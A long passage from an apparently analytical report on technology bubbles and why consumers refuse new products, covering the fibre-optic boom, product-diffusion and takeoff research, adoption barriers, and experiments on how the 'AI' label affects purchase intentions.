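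Some economists think society benefits from such booms. Morck (2021) points out that research and development is worth several times more to society than to the firms that pay for it, so firms do too little of it. A mania that funds a new technology may make up some of the shortfall, even though the investors lose. Harford is more critical and concludes that greedy investors never learn.

### The fibre-optic buildout around 2000

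In the late 1990s, telephone and internet companies laid fibre-optic cable, which carries data as pulses of light, across America and under the oceans. In late 2000 the writer George Gilder wrote that fibre optics was changing society much more deeply than computers had (quoted in Bloomberg's *‘I Believe It’s a Bubble’*, 2025).

The forecasts behind the spending assumed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Executives of WorldCom, a telephone company that owned the large internet carrier UUNET, repeated this figure for years. In May 2000 one of them, Mike O'Dell, predicted that traffic would grow by a factor of one million to ten million over the next five years.

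Odlyzko, then a researcher at AT&T, estimated at the time that traffic was only about doubling each year. At that rate, traffic would grow 32-fold in five years. If it doubled every 100 days, it would grow about 12-fold in one year and about 300,000-fold in five. After five years, a network built for O'Dell's lower forecast would have had room for about 10,000 times as much traffic as came.

In the five years after a 1996 law opened the American telephone market to more competition, companies spent more than $500 billion, mostly borrowed, on cable, switches and mobile networks. Meanwhile, engineers multiplied the capacity of cable already in the ground by sending many colours of light down one strand of fibre. By one widely quoted estimate, less than 3% of the fibre was in use in 2002. The price of long-distance capacity fell by around 90%.

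Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fibre-optic network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt, and a controlling stake in the company later sold for $250 million. Shares in Corning, which made glass fibre for such networks, fell from more than $100 in 2000 to less than $2 in 2002. WorldCom's bankruptcy in July 2002 was the largest in American history until then, though accounting fraud also contributed to it.

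Consumers did not refuse the internet. About half of American adults used it in 2000, more than nine in ten do now, and streaming video eventually filled much of the spare cable. Yet internet traffic would meet the five conditions for a refused product if measured against O'Dell's forecast, because uptake came to far less than a quarter of the number he gave. A shortfall can arise entirely because the forecast was too high, so the test of refusal has to include the reason for the shortfall as well as its size.

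Railway track and buried fibre were still useful when demand caught up ten or twenty years later, so new owners who had bought them cheaply could make money. AI chips go out of date within several years, so the buildings and power connections left by an AI boom would be worth more to a later owner than the computers.

### Whether the investors were foolish

If foolish buyers caused the losses, a careful observer might foresee the next crash. Goldfarb and Kirsch's emphasis on novices suggests this. But Campbell and Turner (2012) argue in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* that the usual picture of amateurs losing their savings in the 1840s is wrong.

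The disagreement is partly about what "novice" means. Goldfarb and Kirsch also include people who know about investing but are new to a particular kind of asset, so an experienced owner of canal shares could be a novice with railways. This broad definition makes the factor harder to test, because almost everyone is a novice when a technology is really new.

Pastor and Veronesi, in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, explain how share prices can rise and fall during a technology boom even if investors are rational. In their model, only a few firms use the technology early on, so its failure would hurt their shareholders but not the wider economy. Investors can spread that risk across many holdings, so they don't demand much extra return for it. As wide adoption becomes more likely, a disappointment would hurt the whole economy. Investors then demand a higher return, which lowers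 prices, so shares in the innovative firms can fall because the technology is succeeding.

Pastor and Veronesi find support for their model in American railways between 1830 and 1861 and in the internet between 1992 and 2005. The model implies that people can recognise these bubbles afterwards but can't predict them. Goldfarb and Kirsch object that rational models like this one don't explain why bubbles are more likely when novices arrive. The process the model describes and the arrival of novices may both have affected prices in 2000, but the model doesn't easily explain the share price of eToys, which depended on investors believing in one unprofitable shop.

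### Goldfarb's rating of AI

Goldfarb and Kirsch score each technology from 0 to 8, with 8 the most likely to produce a bubble. In 2025 Goldfarb told the journalist Brian Merchant that AI is an 8. He said it has all four factors: uncertainty about how firms will make money, companies that depend on AI, inexperienced investors and a powerful story. Aviation and broadcast radio are the closest matches to AI among the book's cases.

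A score of 8 is a prediction about share prices, not about whether people will refuse AI. Most people ended up using both of the technologies that AI most resembles. The score also depends on judgment, which is harder to exercise well during a boom than fifty years later. Goldfarb and Kirsch say that a bubble may fail to form even when every factor is present, and one chapter of their book discusses technologies that should have had bubbles but did not.

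Firms' dependence on one technology is the factor that fits AI least well. Some AI companies sell nothing else, but Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which are among the largest spenders, make large profits from advertising, software or shopping. Meta has already absorbed about $92 billion of losses at Reality Labs. Global Crossing had no other business to fall back on. Profits from other businesses make bankruptcy less likely for these firms, but they don't stop a share price from falling or make the spending worthwhile.

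Past price rises are also a poor guide to crashes. The Harvard economist Robin Greenwood and his colleagues tracked prices for two years after every episode in American stock market history that might have been a bubble. *Are we in an AI bubble?* (Guo, 2026) reports that about half of these episodes were not bubbles. Health care shares more than doubled in two years in the late 1970s and then kept rising.

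Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, show that a standard statistical test is unreliable during a technology boom. The test looks for prices that rise explosively, meaning at an accelerating rate, and treats this as a sign of speculation. But sound prices can also accelerate. In their model, the logarithm of the price that a company's future dividends justify is

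f = d + C + T, where T = δ₁ + ρδ₂ + ρ²δ₃ + …

d is the logarithm of the current dividend and C is a constant. Each δ is the extra dividend growth from the technology in a future year, and ρ, about 0.97, gives later years slightly less weight. If investors learn that a technology will add two percentage points to dividend growth in each of the next ten years, T is about 0.175, so the price should rise by about 19% at once, even without speculation. In practice, the extra growth builds to a peak and then fades, and T climbs steeply as the peak approaches.

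Chen and colleagues simulated markets with a technology boom but no bubble, then ran a test for bubbles that should have given a false alarm about 5% of the time. It gave one in 93% of the simulations when applied to share prices, and in all of them when applied to the ratio of prices to dividends. If the tests that Sorescu and colleagues used have a similar weakness, some of the bubbles in their 73% may have been justified price rises that later reversed.

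To correct for this, Chen and colleagues estimated how much of the price movement productivity, investment in information technology and patents could explain, then tested the rest for explosive growth. In the dot-com years, they found it from December 1999 to March 2000, just before the crash. In the AI rally of 2020 to 2025, they found none in the overall index, although Tesla and Apple still showed signs of it.

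The result for AI is weaker than it looks, because a boom can itself increase investment and patenting, and the method would then count some of the speculation as sound value. The researchers accept this, and say that failing to detect a bubble does not prove there was none. The problem is more serious for the question of whether consumers will refuse AI, because the method treats heavy investment in data centres as support for the price whether or not customers use them.

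Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, judge each part of the industry separately. They see signs of a bubble in privately owned companies that build AI models, in application firms with thin profits and in speculative data-centre projects. They see much better support for the largest listed suppliers, citing the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue of $81.6 billion in a single quarter. But most of that money comes from companies building AI capacity. Corning and Cisco, which made network equipment, also had strong sales until the companies laying fibre stopped buying. A supplier's revenue is therefore evidence of what builders expect, but only indirect evidence of what users will pay.

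The analyst Azeem Azhar tracks the AI boom with several gauges, one of which compares the industry's revenue with its investment. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 this was the only gauge in the danger zone, because spending on data centres and chips was growing much faster than revenue from AI products. Azhar still calls it a boom when one gauge is in that zone, and a bubble when three are. Of the measures applied to AI here, the revenue gauge comes closest to showing whether customers are paying enough.

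## What sales records show about takeoff and stalls

Sales to households are more direct evidence of what consumers want than share prices or a chipmaker's revenue. Marketing researchers have collected yearly sales for refrigerators, video recorders, personal computers and dozens of other household goods, going back as far as 1898 for cars. These records show how long successful products sold poorly before they caught on, and how often sales later fell and recovered. They show much less about products that consumers refused, because researchers rarely collected sales of products that failed.

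### The Bass model

Much of this research builds on a model that the American marketing professor Frank Bass published in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). Bass assumed that a person's chance of buying a new product for the first time depends on how many others already have it. Sales in any year are

S = (p + qF)(1 − F)m

Here m is the market potential, the number of people who will ever buy, and F is the share of them who have already bought. The other (1 − F)m people have not yet bought, and each has a chance of p + qF of buying this year. The term p is the chance of buying without influence from earlier buyers, perhaps because of an advertisement, and q measures how strongly earlier buyers influence later ones.

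Suppose 10 million people will eventually buy, p is 0.01 and q is 0.4. Sales are 100,000 in the first year and about 139,000 in the second, peak at just over a million in the eleventh, and then fall because few people are left to buy. Bass tested the model on eleven household durables, and it predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well when he applied it to past data.

This model assumes that everyone counted in m eventually buys, so it can represent a refused product only as one with a small m. At launch, a forecaster most needs to know m, but it is hard to estimate from early sales. The table compares the market above with one where m is only one million, p is 0.1 and q is 0.54.

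| Year | Sales if 10 million will ever buy | Sales if 1 million will ever buy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 139,000 | 139,000 |
| 3 | 191,000 | 174,000 |
| 4 | 260,000 | 190,000 |
| 5 | 350,000 | 169,000 |

For the first two years, sales in the two markets look the same, and the gap in the third year is small enough that a weak Christmas season could explain it.

The model also explains little about the period before a product catches on. In *Innovation Diffusion*, Muller and Peres call it "agnostic about the process prior to takeoff". It assumes that earlier buyers begin to influence others at once, but real products often sell very little for years. Researchers have often avoided this problem by starting their data at takeoff, which leaves out every product that never took off.

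### Finding the takeoff

Golder and Tellis (1997), in *Will It Ever Fly?*, were the first to study takeoff. In their sample of 31 successful American product categories, from cars to satellite television, sales typically stayed low for years and then jumped by more than 400% on average. Many of the managers they spoke to did not know that successful products usually had a takeoff, and tended to forecast growth in a straight line.

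Percentage growth alone can't identify a takeoff, since a product that goes from 1,000 sales to 4,000 has grown by 300% and is still tiny. Golder and Tellis therefore set a threshold that falls as the base rises. A product takes off in the first year when its growth exceeds the threshold for its previous year's sales. Here is how the rule works on an invented appliance, with invented thresholds:

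| Year | Sales | Growth | Growth needed from that base | Takeoff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | | | |
| 2 | 20,000 | 300% | 500% | No |
| 3 | 50,000 | 150% | 400% | No |
| 4 | 75,000 | 50% | 300% | No |
| 5 | 300,000 | 300% | 250% | Yes |

In a hypothetical example, sales grew by 300% in both the second and fifth years, but only the fifth-year jump started from a large enough base to count as takeoff. *Modeling Global Spill-Over of New Product Takeoff* (van Everdingen, Fok and Stremersch, 2008) reports that growth in digital camera sales in Italy first exceeded the takeoff threshold in 2001. The threshold in that paper depends on penetration instead of the previous year's sales.

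The rule picked the right year in more than 90% of Golder and Tellis's categories. Such agreement is partly built in, at least in the later version that van Everdingen and colleagues took from a study of European markets. They explain that its designers adjusted the threshold until it picked the years that looked like takeoffs on a graph. The rule therefore makes judgments by eye consistent, but it can't detect a takeoff until sales have jumped.

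### How long products wait

Golder and Tellis predicted takeoffs with a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a product will take off in a given year if it has not already done so. Suppose that chance is 10% in the first year, 15% in the second and 20% in the third. The chance that the product has still not taken off after three years is 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8, or about 61%. In their model, a lower price or higher market penetration raises the yearly chance by multiplying it.

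The 16 product categories introduced after the Second World War took off six years after launch on average. By then the price had fallen to 63% of its launch level and 1.7% of potential buyers had the product. Many products took off when their price was near $1,000, $500 or $100. Categories introduced before the war had taken 18 years, about as long as the office fax machine took after 1968.

Six years is longer than the five years the admission rule allows when a product's forecast gave no date, so some of these successes could have been counted as refused shortly before they took off.

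Golder and Tellis's model predicted when products would take off with an average error of 1.9 years for forecasts made at launch and 1.2 years for those made a year ahead. That accuracy is useful for products that will take off. But the sample included only successful products, so these errors don't measure how well the model would identify products that never take off.

Falling prices may also be partly a result of rising sales, because makers can spread their costs over more units. Golder and Tellis accept that this biases their estimates. In *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations*, Agarwal and Bayus argue instead, based on American innovations from the past 150 years, that sales take off once new firms have entered the market and improved on the primitive early versions of a product. But firms also enter because they expect sales to grow, so the arrival of many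 new firms is weak evidence that consumers are about to buy.

The wait for takeoff varies widely between countries. Van Everdingen and her colleagues studied eight high-tech products, including mobile phones, internet access and DVD players, in 55 countries. Among the products that took off, the average wait ranged from 1.5 years in Switzerland to 9.3 years in Indonesia. A product's yearly chance of taking off peaked about three years after launch.

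A product's takeoff in one country made it more likely to take off in neighbouring countries, but a launch abroad alone had no detectable effect. In one model, a product with a 45% chance of taking off in Canada in a given year would have a 56% chance if it had already taken off in the United States. Chandrasekaran and Tellis compared 16 products in 31 countries for *Global Takeoff of New Products* (2008) and found that the wait for takeoff had been getting shorter.

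### Growth, slowdown and the saddle

Golder and Tellis (2004), in *Growing, Growing, Gone*, found that sales of new consumer durables typically grew by 45% a year for eight years after takeoff, nearly 20-fold in total, then fell by 15% and stayed below their earlier peak for five years. The decline began when 34% of the population had the product, about half of those who eventually would. Products with the largest sales increases at takeoff tended to have the largest declines.

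A 15% fall in sales would hurt a firm much more if it had built for continued growth. If it had planned for another year of 45% growth and the whole fall came in that year, it would sell only 59% of what it had prepared to make.

Golder and Tellis partly attribute the pattern to informational cascades, in which people take other people's purchases as a sign that a product is good. Cascades can also reduce sales, as when some buyers hold off during a recession and others notice and may hold off too.

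A deep drop in sales followed by a recovery past the old peak is called a saddle, after its shape on a graph. *Getting a Grip on the Saddle*, by Chandrasekaran and Tellis, is the widest study and uses sales of ten products in 19 countries, mostly between 1950 and 2008. Six were kitchen and laundry appliances, and the others were DVD players, personal computers, video recorders and video cameras. In the study, a saddle starts when sales fall for at least two years in a row, to at least 10% below the peak.

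In 148 of the 156 cases in which a product had taken off in a country, sales later fell in this way. The fall began an average of nine years after takeoff, at about 30% penetration. Sales had recovered in 120 of the 148 by the end of the data. In those 120 cases, the saddle lasted an average of eight years, and sales fell an average of 29% to their lowest point.

Saddles are this common partly because the definition is loose. Only 46% of the 156 cases qualify if sales must drop by at least 20% and then recover. Chandrasekaran and Tellis cite a similar earlier finding of saddles in up to half of 32 American consumer electronics products.

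Chandrasekaran and Tellis tested three explanations. One comes from Geoffrey Moore, whose book shaped the Segway's strategy. Moore argued that a chasm separates enthusiasts from ordinary buyers, who don't trust the enthusiasts' recommendations, so sales fall once the enthusiasts have all bought. The data supported this for electronics but not for appliances. The test was indirect, though, because it showed that a product's sales tended to fall at similar levels of market penetration in different countries, which could also happen if the first wave of demand was running out.

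Recessions explained some of the falls in appliance sales. German dishwasher sales, for example, peaked in 1973 and dropped with the economy in 1974. Bursts of new patents preceded saddles in both appliance and electronics sales, and also helped electronics sales recover. This suggests that buyers put off purchases until better models arrived.

### Cases that never recover

A standard hazard model assumes that every case will have the event eventually. Chandrasekaran and Tellis instead used a split-population model, which allows for a group that never will. If c is the share of cases in that group, and S is the chance that one of the others is still waiting after a given time, then the share of all cases still waiting is

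c + (1 − c)S

The two groups look the same while they wait, so the model estimates c from how many cases are still waiting after a long time. Almost all the cases that can recover should have done so by then.

The estimated share of cases that would never recover, c, was close to zero for appliances and 11% for electronics. When the data ended, 16 of the 52 electronics cases (31%) had not recovered, but most of those would still recover under the model.

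DVD players account for nine of the 16, since by 2008 their sales had recovered in only one of the ten countries where they had fallen. Chandrasekaran and Tellis expected recoveries elsewhere, based on industry reports. Streaming has since replaced most DVD viewing, so those recoveries probably never came. If none did, those nine cases and the video recorders in Portugal and Spain, whose sales never regained their peak, bring the share of permanent declines to at least 11 of 52, or 21%. That is nearly twice the model's estimate, which was based on data that streaming had not yet affected.

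### Records of survivors

All of these averages come from products that succeeded. Chandrasekaran and Tellis started from takeoff partly to avoid products "that simply failed". Van Everdingen and her colleagues warn that their sample may have a "success bias" and say data on failed products are extremely hard to get worldwide.

In 31 of the 308 cases in their study, the product had not yet taken off. Allowing for these cases, rather than leaving them out, raises the average wait for takeoff from 4.5 years to 5.2. For digital cameras, which had not taken off in 13 of 29 countries, the wait rises from 2.8 years to 5.3. Yet digital cameras eventually succeeded almost everywhere. Nobody has made the equivalent correction for products like the Picturephone, which are missing from the data altogether.

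The teaching notes *Take-off Disruption* describe new products as either taking off or dying, without a long period of flat sales. That was true of Quibi but not of the Segway, which sold in small numbers for 18 years.

### What a forecaster can tell early

A product that will take off next year, one in a saddle and one that has stalled for good can all have the same disappointing sales for several years. Additional years of sales data help to tell them apart, and the split-population formula gives a rough estimate of how much.

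The table below assumes that half of new products never take off, a share no sales study has measured. It gives the others a one-in-six chance of taking off each year, which matches the six-year average time to takeoff. For saddles, it uses the estimate that 11% of electronics cases never recover, and gives the rest a 15% chance of recovering each year, which roughly matches their average saddle of 6.6 years.

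| Years of waiting | Chance that a product still waiting never takes off | Chance that a product still in a slump never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11% |
| 5 | 71% | 22% |
| 10 | 86% | 39% |
| 15 | 94% | 59% |

Using only the published averages would put every figure in the middle column at zero, because every product in the samples took off. The slump column is more reliable, but if the share that never recovers is twice as high, as the DVD player data suggest, the ten-year figure rises from 39% to about 59%. Two bad years after fast growth are therefore weak evidence of refusal, while ten years of low sales since launch are fairly strong evidence.

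Other information can help sooner than waiting for more sales data. A takeoff in a similar country is a good sign, and a rival that does the same job better is a bad one, as DVD players were for video recorders. Evidence of use is especially helpful, because sales records don't show whether people use what they bought. Sales records for 3D televisions would show a takeoff, although most owners ignored the 3D feature.

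Use matters even more for subscriptions, which customers can cancel. Muller and Peres point out that most researchers have treated services like durable goods and ignored the customers who leave. A count of everyone who ever ordered from Webvan would have kept rising even as many of them left. AI companies mostly sell services, so the number of people who have tried a chatbot is a poor measure of how many still use it and pay.

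## Why buyers reject new products, and which traits predict it

Early sales rarely show whether a product will take off later or has stalled for good. A forecaster can examine the product itself much sooner, often before launch, so it would help to know which traits lead buyers to refuse it. Scholars have proposed lists of such traits since the 1960s. There is plenty of evidence that these traits influence individual buyers, but much weaker evidence that they predict which products will fail.

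### Rogers's five attributes

The sociologist Everett Rogers set out the standard theory of how new things spread in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). He argued that people decide whether to adopt something new partly by how they perceive five of its attributes. The definitions here follow *Diffusion of Innovations and the Theory of Planned Behavior in Information Systems* (Weigel, Hazen and colleagues, 2014), and the examples come from the refused products.

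| Attribute | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | How much better the product seems than what it replaces | Iridium's phone cost far more than a mobile and was no better in cities |
| Compatibility | How well it fits people's values, experience and needs | Picturephone users had to be seen, which few of them wanted |
| Complexity | How hard it seems to understand and use | Humane's pin replaced a familiar screen with speech and a projection on the palm |
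| Trialability | Whether people can try it on a small scale first | Viewtron's customers had to buy a $900 terminal to find out if they liked the service |
| Observability | Whether other people can see the results | Everyone could see a Segway rider |

Rogers expected observability to help a product, since people who see a neighbour benefit may want the same thing. The Segway suggests it can also hurt a product, because people saw riders moving slowly along the pavement and getting in the way.

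All five attributes are perceptions, so two people can rate the same product differently, and its makers may rate it much more highly than the buyers they hope to reach.

### Barriers to adoption

The marketing scholars S. Ram and Jagdish Sheth complained that most research dealt with successful innovations. Their 1989 paper, *Consumer resistance to innovations*, describes five barriers that lead customers to resist new products.

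A usage barrier arises when a product doesn't fit people's routines. Car-pooling, for example, forces people to agree on when to leave work and what to listen to on the way home. A value barrier arises when the product offers too little for its price. RCA's videodisc player could play films but not record them, and it cost much more than a video recorder, which did both. Buyers may also see a risk of injury, wasted money, a faulty product or ridicule.

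Ram and Sheth called the other two barriers, tradition and image, psychological. Because of tradition, many people in the 1980s were unwilling to find a partner through a computer. The image barrier comes from stereotypes. For example, buyers avoided good Indian machine tools because they distrusted goods from poor countries.

Ram and Sheth also distinguished people who are indifferent to a product from those who postpone buying it and those who campaign against it. Early owners of diesel cars complained so loudly about fuel costs and maintenance that they put off other drivers. Postponing is often sensible. Many people who wanted a personal computer in the 1980s were waiting for a better and cheaper one, and Ram and Sheth thought they were right to wait.

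Sellers can sometimes get around a barrier without persuading consumers. Housewives at first saw little point in a dishwasher, since their families helped with the washing-up and the dishes needed rinsing anyway. Manufacturers instead sold the machines to house builders, who fitted them in new kitchens, and families then found them useful. Television makers got 3D into homes in much the same way, but most owners ignored it.

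Ram and Sheth's list of five barriers fits successes almost as well as failures. Their examples of resistance include microwave ovens, personal computers and dating by computer, all of which later became ordinary. Nearly every new product meets at least one of the barriers, so a forecaster learns little from finding one.

### Gourville's factor of nine

John Gourville, a marketing professor at Harvard Business School, argues in *Eager Sellers and Stony Buyers* (2006) that there is a mismatch of nine to one between what innovators think consumers want and what consumers really want.

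The argument starts from loss aversion, a finding of Kahneman and Tversky that people feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. A Webvan customer no longer had to drive to the shop, but could no longer pick out the best cut of meat. Gourville estimates that buyers weigh what they give up about three times as heavily as what they gain. If G is the gain and L the loss, they buy only when

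G > 3L

The developers have worked on the new product for months or years and have come to think of it as normal. To them its benefits are things that people would miss, so they count G three times, and expect people to buy whenever

3G > L

Suppose buyers give up something worth $30. Developers expect the product to sell if its gain is worth more than $10, but buyers want a gain worth more than $90. A product with a gain worth $50 looks like a certain success to its developers, but buyers reject it.

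Experiments support the buyers' half of this fairly well. The economist Richard Thaler and his colleagues gave some people coffee mugs and asked what they would sell them for. They asked people without mugs how much money they would take instead of one. On average, owners wanted $7.12 in one trial and $7.00 in another, while the others would take $3.12 and $3.50. With hunting licences, lottery tickets and wine, owners wanted two to four times as much as other people would pay. The economist Jack Knetsch found a similar reluctance to swap. Given a free choice, 56% of his students took a mug and 44% took a chocolate bar. But when he handed out one or the other and then offered an exchange, only about one in ten accepted.

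Three is therefore a reasonable middle value for buyers, although the mug trials that Gourville describes in most detail give ratios of 2.3 and 2.0. He has no measurement for developers. He cites experiments in which people who know the answer to a puzzle overestimate how many others will solve it, which suggest the direction of the developers' bias but not its size. The mismatch is four if both sides are biased by a factor of two, sixteen if both are biased by a factor of four, and three if buyers are biased by a factor of three and developers aren't biased.

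The buyers' half also has a rival explanation. Weaver and Frederick, in *A Reference Price Theory of the Endowment Effect*, argue that people don't want to trade on bad terms. Someone who thinks mugs cost $7 in the shops will refuse to sell one for $4, even without being attached to it, and someone who values a mug at $3 won't pay $7. If this explains the laboratory results, the experiments reveal little about how much people dislike giving up a habit, because a habit has no shop price.

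Forecasts for the refused products were too high by widely varying factors, not consistently by nine. Segway sold 6,000 machines in its first 18 months, against projections of 50,000 to 100,000, which were 8 to 17 times too high. Humane's first-year target was ten times its orders, and Quibi's was about 15 times its subscribers. Iridium's forecast was about 90 times too high, and the Picturephone's more than 200 times.

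Gourville's more useful idea is to compare how much a product improves things with how much people must change their behaviour to use it. TiVo was a bigger improvement than the DVD player because it could pause live television and find programmes by itself. Yet by the end of 2005 Americans had bought only 4 million TiVo recorders and more than 80 million DVD players. People could use a DVD player much as they had used a video recorder, with a disc in place of a tape.

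Whether buyers adopt a new product can depend heavily on whether the old one remains available. The United States issued new dollar coins in the 1970s and again around 2000 but kept the dollar bill, and people went on using the bill. Canada withdrew its one-dollar and two-dollar notes after introducing coins, and Canadians now use the coins routinely.

### What the meta-analyses measured

In *Innovation characteristics and innovation adoption-implementation*, Tornatzky and Klein (1982) reviewed 75 articles on the traits of innovations for a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. Most of the articles did not report enough data to use. For example, only seven of the 21 studies of complexity reported the numbers needed.

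They therefore counted how many studies found a positive link with adoption and how many found a negative one. All five usable studies of relative advantage found a positive link. If positive and negative results were equally likely, this would happen 3.1% of the time. The corresponding figure for compatibility, based on 13 studies, was 4.6%. Complexity was linked to less adoption in six of seven studies. At least six would show this by chance 6.2% of the time, just above the usual 5% limit. This method does not measure how strong a link is.

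Weigel and colleagues estimated how strongly a technology's attributes correlate with people's readiness to adopt it. They started from 964 works that cited Tornatzky and Klein and kept 58 that reported such a correlation for information technology.

| Attribute | Correlations | People | Average correlation | Range expected to hold 80% of true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | 38 | 9,366 | 0.43 | 0.19 to 0.66 |
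| Relative advantage | 32 | 7,303 | 0.42 | 0.15 to 0.69 |
| Observability | 11 | 4,129 | 0.38 | 0.09 to 0.66 |
| Trialability | 11 | 3,730 | 0.32 | 0.09 to 0.55 |
| Complexity | 51 | 12,825 | −0.28 | −0.60 to 0.04 |

A correlation of 0.42 is moderate. About 64% of people who see more advantage in a product than the typical person does will also be more willing than the typical person to adopt it, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

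These correlations are of limited help to a forecaster because most compare people who were asked about the same product. Internet banking customers who saw more advantage in it were keener to use it, and the same was probably true of Quibi's subscribers, so the correlation doesn't show which product will have more keen people than reluctant ones. The studies also often measured perceived advantage and keenness in the same questionnaire, so a person in a generous mood would rate both higher. Many of the 58 studies dealt with systems that employers or institutions, not consumers, had chosen, such as planning software and telemedicine.

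*Generalizations on consumer innovation adoption* (2011), another meta-analysis, confirms that different things drive people's intention to adopt an innovation and their actual adoption of it. People say they intend to adopt innovations that are more complex, fit their needs and carry less uncertainty. They actually adopt innovations that are simpler and have a larger advantage over what they had before. A launch survey could therefore find enthusiasm for a complicated gadget that few people would end up using. Age, income and similar characteristics explained little at either stage.

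A second group of meta-analyses compares products, which is closer to the question here. In *Why some new products are more successful than others* (2001), David Henard and David Szymanski examined 24 possible predictors of a new product's performance. The strongest on average were the product's advantage, the potential of its market, how well it met customers' needs, the firm's skill in the work before development, and the resources dedicated to it. But firms give the most money to the products they already expect to do well, so the link between resources and performance doesn't show that spending more would have rescued a weak product.

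*Understanding New Product Project Performance* (2006) gives a different ranking, with product advantage fourth, behind cooperation within the organisation, the working relationship between researchers and marketers, and general skill at product development. Of 34 variables, 22 had a significant relationship with performance, but only 12 had a sizable one.

Heiner Evanschitzky and colleagues updated Henard and Szymanski's 2001 work in *Success Factors of Product Innovation* (2012), using 233 studies and 2,618 effect sizes. The effects were generally weaker than in 2001, and the common success factors seemed to matter less over time. Evanschitzky and colleagues speculate that managers had learned what works, so doing it no longer set a firm apart. The early estimates may also have been too high, since journals prefer striking results. The 2006 analysis lists this publication bias as a limitation.

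As in the surveys of failure rates, managers supplied much of this evidence after they knew whether the product had succeeded. Hindsight may therefore make even the best-supported predictor, an advantage over existing products, look stronger than it is.

### Scoring the ten cases

Six traits that can count against a product cover most of what these accounts have in common. A product has a small gain if most intended buyers already had something that did the job nearly as well. Its price is high if it cost at least twice as much as that substitute. It needs a new habit if people had to change a routine to use it, and it lacks a cheap trial if they had to pay in full before using it in daily life. The last two traits are that the product is of little use until other people have it and that it is awkward to use around others.

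The table applies these definitions to the six products that never reached a mass market, the four that people later adopted in another form, and two successes.

| Product | Small gain | High price | New habit | No cheap trial | Needs other users | Awkward in company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iridium | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | 3 |
| Segway | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 5 |
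| 3D television | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | 2 |
| Quibi | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | 2 |
| Meta's headsets | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Humane AI Pin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 5 |
| Picturephone | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Videotex | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 5 |
| Office fax, 1968 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
| Webvan | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | 2 |
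| *Microwave oven, 1967* | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 3 |
| *Smartphone, 2007* | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 3 |

The most common trait is a small gain over the substitute, which was true of every refused product except the fax. Seven products had a high price and seven had no cheap trial. These are mostly the same products, because a company can't easily let people try something that costs thousands of dollars. Only six required a new habit, fewer than one would expect from Gourville's argument.

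The totals don't separate failures from successes. The microwave oven and the iPhone both succeeded with a score of 3, higher than the scores of Quibi, Webvan and 3D television, which failed. Amana's countertop microwave cost $495 when it came out in 1967, well over $4,000 in today's money. Families had to learn a new way of cooking, and Ram and Sheth recall that many feared the radiation. Yet roughly nine in ten American homes had a microwave by the late 1990s. The iPhone cost $499 with a two-year contract in 2007, when phone companies gave away ordinary handsets.

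With six traits and ten cases, it is easy to find a rule that fits. "Small gain or high price" describes all ten refused products, but it also describes the microwave and the smartphone, which buyers adopted. Scoring only the failures would have hidden these exceptions.

Several of the scores could also be reversed. A Picturephone user had to sit still in front of a camera, which might count as a new habit. Tourists could try a Segway cheaply on a guided tour. Scores also depend on when they are assigned. In 1991, before mobile networks had spread, a fair judge would have scored Iridium as a large gain.

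Small gain is the only trait that separates the two successes from nearly all the failures, and it is the easiest to misjudge in advance. Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, would have marked the iPhone "Yes" for small gain in 2007, when he laughed at it and said it would not appeal to business customers because it had no keyboard.

Two successes are also too few for comparison. If 78% of all successful products had offered only a small gain at launch, two picked at random would both lack that trait about 5% of the time, so finding none in two doesn't rule out that rate. Suppose buyers refuse 25% of heavily funded consumer technologies, near the middle of the rough range of 10% to 40%, and 90% of the refused products offer only a small gain. If 30% of the others do too, a small gain raises a new product's estimated chance of refusal from 25% to 50%, but if 78% of the others do, it raises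 the chance only to 28%.

A chatbot such as ChatGPT has few of the handicaps in the table. It has a free version, runs on a phone or computer that people already own, and is useful to someone who knows no other users. The paid version is harder to sell because its closest substitute is usually a free chatbot, much as Quibi had to compete with free video.

### Putting "artificial intelligence" on the label

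The way a company describes a product can also put buyers off. Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024) summarises six experiments by the university's Mesut Cicek and his colleagues, with more than 1,000 American adults. In one, two groups read the same description of a smart television, except that only one version mentioned AI. People who saw the term were less willing to buy. Cicek attributes the drop to lower emotional trust, and it was larger for products that seemed risky, such as medical devices and financial services.

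Hotels and restaurants may face a similar penalty. Hollenbeck's *Disclosing AI Integration in Hospitality Services Can Erode Customer Trust* describes a later study involving Dogan Gursoy, a co-author of the 2024 paper. The study found that telling customers a service uses AI can lower their trust in it when the service depends on personal contact, as dining recommendations do.

The 2025 and 2026 experiments described here test questions related to Cicek's but don't repeat the same design, and their results vary. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports the opposite effect for one kind of work. The researchers told 396 people about a company that used either an AI or a human to make sure it met its moral obligations. For products with little moral risk, average purchase intention was 5.14 with the AI and 4.64 with the human, a small to moderate difference of 0.42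 standard deviations. The difference was somewhat smaller for products with high moral risk, but still favoured the AI.

Cicek's readers chose between a product with AI and one with no mention of it, while these participants compared AI with a person. People may prefer a machine for jobs where they suspect a human of cutting corners, and a human when they want warmth.

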